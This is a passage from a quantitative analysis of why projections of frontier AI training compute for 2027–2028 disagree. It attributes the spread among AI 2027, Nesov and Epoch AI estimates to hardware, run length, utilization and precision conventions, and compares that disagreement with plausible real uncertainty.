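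| Factor | Agent-2 ÷ Nesov's model of 2027 | Logarithm | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's hardware | 1.54 | +0.19 | 26% |
| Allocation share | 1.25 | +0.10 | 13% |
| Run length | 3.67 | +0.56 | 78% |
| MFU | 0.75 | −0.12 | −17% |
| Total | 5.27 | +0.72 | 100% |

Nesov's figure covers only pretraining, while Agent-2's also includes other stages. Agent-2's pretraining alone uses about 8e27 FLOP, 2.5 times Nesov's total. Nearly half of the original gap on a logarithmic scale therefore comes from counting different stages, so run length accounts for less of the gap than it appears to.

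On this narrower comparison, Nesov assigns more hardware to pretraining than AI 2027 does (1 million H100e against 770,000), but for about a quarter of the time. Neither forecaster has direct evidence of how a developer will schedule its chips in 2027. A company could pretrain on many chips for three months and then move most of them to reinforcement learning, which would roughly fit both descriptions.

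Treating hardware and run length as independent assumptions can therefore be misleading. AI 2027 fixes their product, chip-time, rather than each one separately. Across all eight projections, chip-time accounts for 101% of the variance and MFU for −1%.

### Do other selections of projections change the ranking?

With only eight rows, one unusual projection could change the result. The next table repeats the calculation for different selections of rows and splits the hardware factor in two, as above.

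| Projections | Highest ÷ lowest | World stock at the date | Share of stock in the run | Run length | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 146 | 36% | 59% | 6% | −1% |
| Without the national project | 26 | 38% | 45% | 23% | −6% |
| Four forecasts | 26 | 22% | 47% | 41% | −9% |
| Four capacity estimates | 22 | 31% | 68% | −1% | 1% |
| Without AI 2027 | 146 | 37% | 62% | 2% | 0% |

Hardware comes first in every selection. Its share drops from 95% to 83% without the national project, and to 69% if only forecasts count.

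The importance of run length depends much more on which projections are compared. It is the second-largest factor among the forecasts but contributes almost nothing to the spread among the capacity estimates, which all use run lengths of 100 to 106 days. The disagreement about run length is between AI 2027 and the other projections in the table, whose runs all last between 91 and 106 days.

Shortening Agent-2's run to the nine-month limit that Epoch AI expects would lower its total by 18%. The shortened run would still last about three times as long as the runs in most of the other projections.

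The table leaves out Nesov's 2025 upper limits for larger Blackwell and Rubin sites, which differ from his Abilene estimate only in hardware. Adding the 2-gigawatt site and the largest Rubin site to the eight rows raises hardware's share slightly, to 96%.

Nesov's revision of his own estimate follows the same pattern. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he calculated that a $140 billion training system, if built in 2028, could train models with about 5e28 FLOP in 16-bit operations. His 2026 estimate for a 2028 model is 2e28 FLOP in 8-bit operations, equivalent to about 1e28 in 16-bit. He cut the assumed hardware capacity by a factor of five, from 1.5e22 to 3e21 FLOP/s, shortened the run by two weeks, and left utilization unchanged. Hardware explains about 91% of the revision and run length the other 9%.

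### When nobody converts the precision

Precision has no effect in these tables because every row is in 16-bit operations. A reader who collected the totals as published would have three in 8-bit operations and five in 16-bit operations. Treating the convention as another factor gives this result for all eight:

| Factor | Share of variance in the unconverted totals |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 94% |
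| Precision convention | 4% |
| Run length | 2% |
| MFU | 0% |

Precision has the second-largest share of the spread here, but only because the highest projection, the national project, is in 8-bit operations. Without that projection, precision's share is −19%, because the other two 8-bit projections, Nesov's forecasts, are the lowest in the common table, and counting them in 8-bit operations moves them closer to the rest.

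Comparing totals that follow different conventions can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Before conversion, Agent-2 appears to use 2.6 times as much compute as Nesov's model of 2027, but on a common basis it uses 5.3 times as much. Excluding the national project, the other seven projections appear to span a factor of 13 before conversion, but they span a factor of 26 on a common basis.

The problem will grow when forecasts rely on Rubin chips, which Nesov expects for a 2029 model. Every 8-bit row in the common table assumes that the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, but Nesov's ratio for Rubin is 4.4. The 4% therefore doesn't indicate how much precision will matter later.

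### Few projections and shared sources

These percentages describe only these eight projections, not forecasts in general. Nesov wrote three, researchers at Epoch AI wrote three, and two come from one table in AI 2027. Counting each author once would leave three opinions about run length and not many more about MFU.

AI 2027 and Nesov also use Epoch AI's work. AI 2027 takes its rate of improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and sets its starting estimates of the largest companies' hardware near the middle of ranges from Epoch AI's study of scaling through 2030. Nesov checks his cost calculations against Epoch AI's trend in price-performance.

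The agreement on MFU is especially weak evidence, because much of it is based on one model, GPT-4. Nesov takes the rumored 20,000 to 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 and applies 40% utilization over three months, which gives 2.1e25 FLOP. Lee measures data center capacity in training runs of that size, at an implied utilization close to GPT-4's, and the ten-gigawatt study also cites GPT-4. OpenAI has never confirmed how many chips it used to train GPT-4 or how long the run took.

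By contrast, outsiders can check projected hardware against images and company statements unrelated to GPT-4. The disagreement about hardware is larger partly because some forecasters count all the hardware at one site, while others count part of a company's or most of a country's.

### Disagreement compared with real uncertainty

An assumption can add nothing to the spread and still be a large source of error. Suppose every forecaster assumed 35% MFU. MFU would then explain none of the differences between their projections, but if runs in 2027 reached only 20%, the assumption would inflate every projection by a factor of 1.75.

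The next table compares the range in the projections with a plausible range for a developer whose total hardware is known. The allocation range comes from the estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The run-length range is the two to nine months that Epoch AI assumed for runs through 2030. The MFU range comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and the goodput range is the earlier estimate for clusters of 100,000 chips.

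| Factor | Range in the projections | Ratio | Plausible range | Ratio | Share of combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a company's hardware | 21–40% | 1.9 | 7–32% | 4.6 | 38% |
| Run length | 91–335 days | 3.7 | 2–9 months | 4.5 | 38% |
| MFU | 30–40% | 1.3 | 17–55% | 3.2 | 23% |
| Goodput | none | 1.0 | 70–93% | 1.3 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the factors vary independently and that every value in a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Both assumptions are crude. A developer that gives a run more chips may finish it sooner, so the real uncertainty about chip-time is probably smaller than the first two rows imply. The ranges also come from different kinds of evidence, and the one for run length is a forecaster's assumption.

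The assumptions rank differently by their contribution to uncertainty than by their contribution to disagreement among forecasters. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) accounts for almost a quarter of the uncertainty but almost none of the disagreement. Measured MFU values vary more than twice as much as the values forecasters assume.

How much MFU matters depends on the kind of training. For pretraining on a large, well-run cluster, 30–50% is a more realistic range than 17–55%, and using it would lower MFU's share of the uncertainty to about 5%. Including reinforcement learning raises that share again, because MFU is lower and less certain at that stage, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of a 2027 run the stage will take up. A forecaster who includes it needs a wider range for MFU than any of the eight projections uses.

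The allocation share has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI had figures for only three companies, even for the share of research and development compute that goes to final runs. More precise chip counts wouldn't narrow this range.

All four forecasts may also be too high. In both sources of forecasts, one model gets 21–40% of a company's hardware, while estimates for OpenAI's largest recent runs are 7–32%. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 29% and 15%, so if later runs resemble recent ones, this difference alone could make all four forecasts about twice too high. The forecasts also leave out goodput. At 80% goodput, every total would be too high by another factor of 1.25, but the spread between the forecasts would not change.
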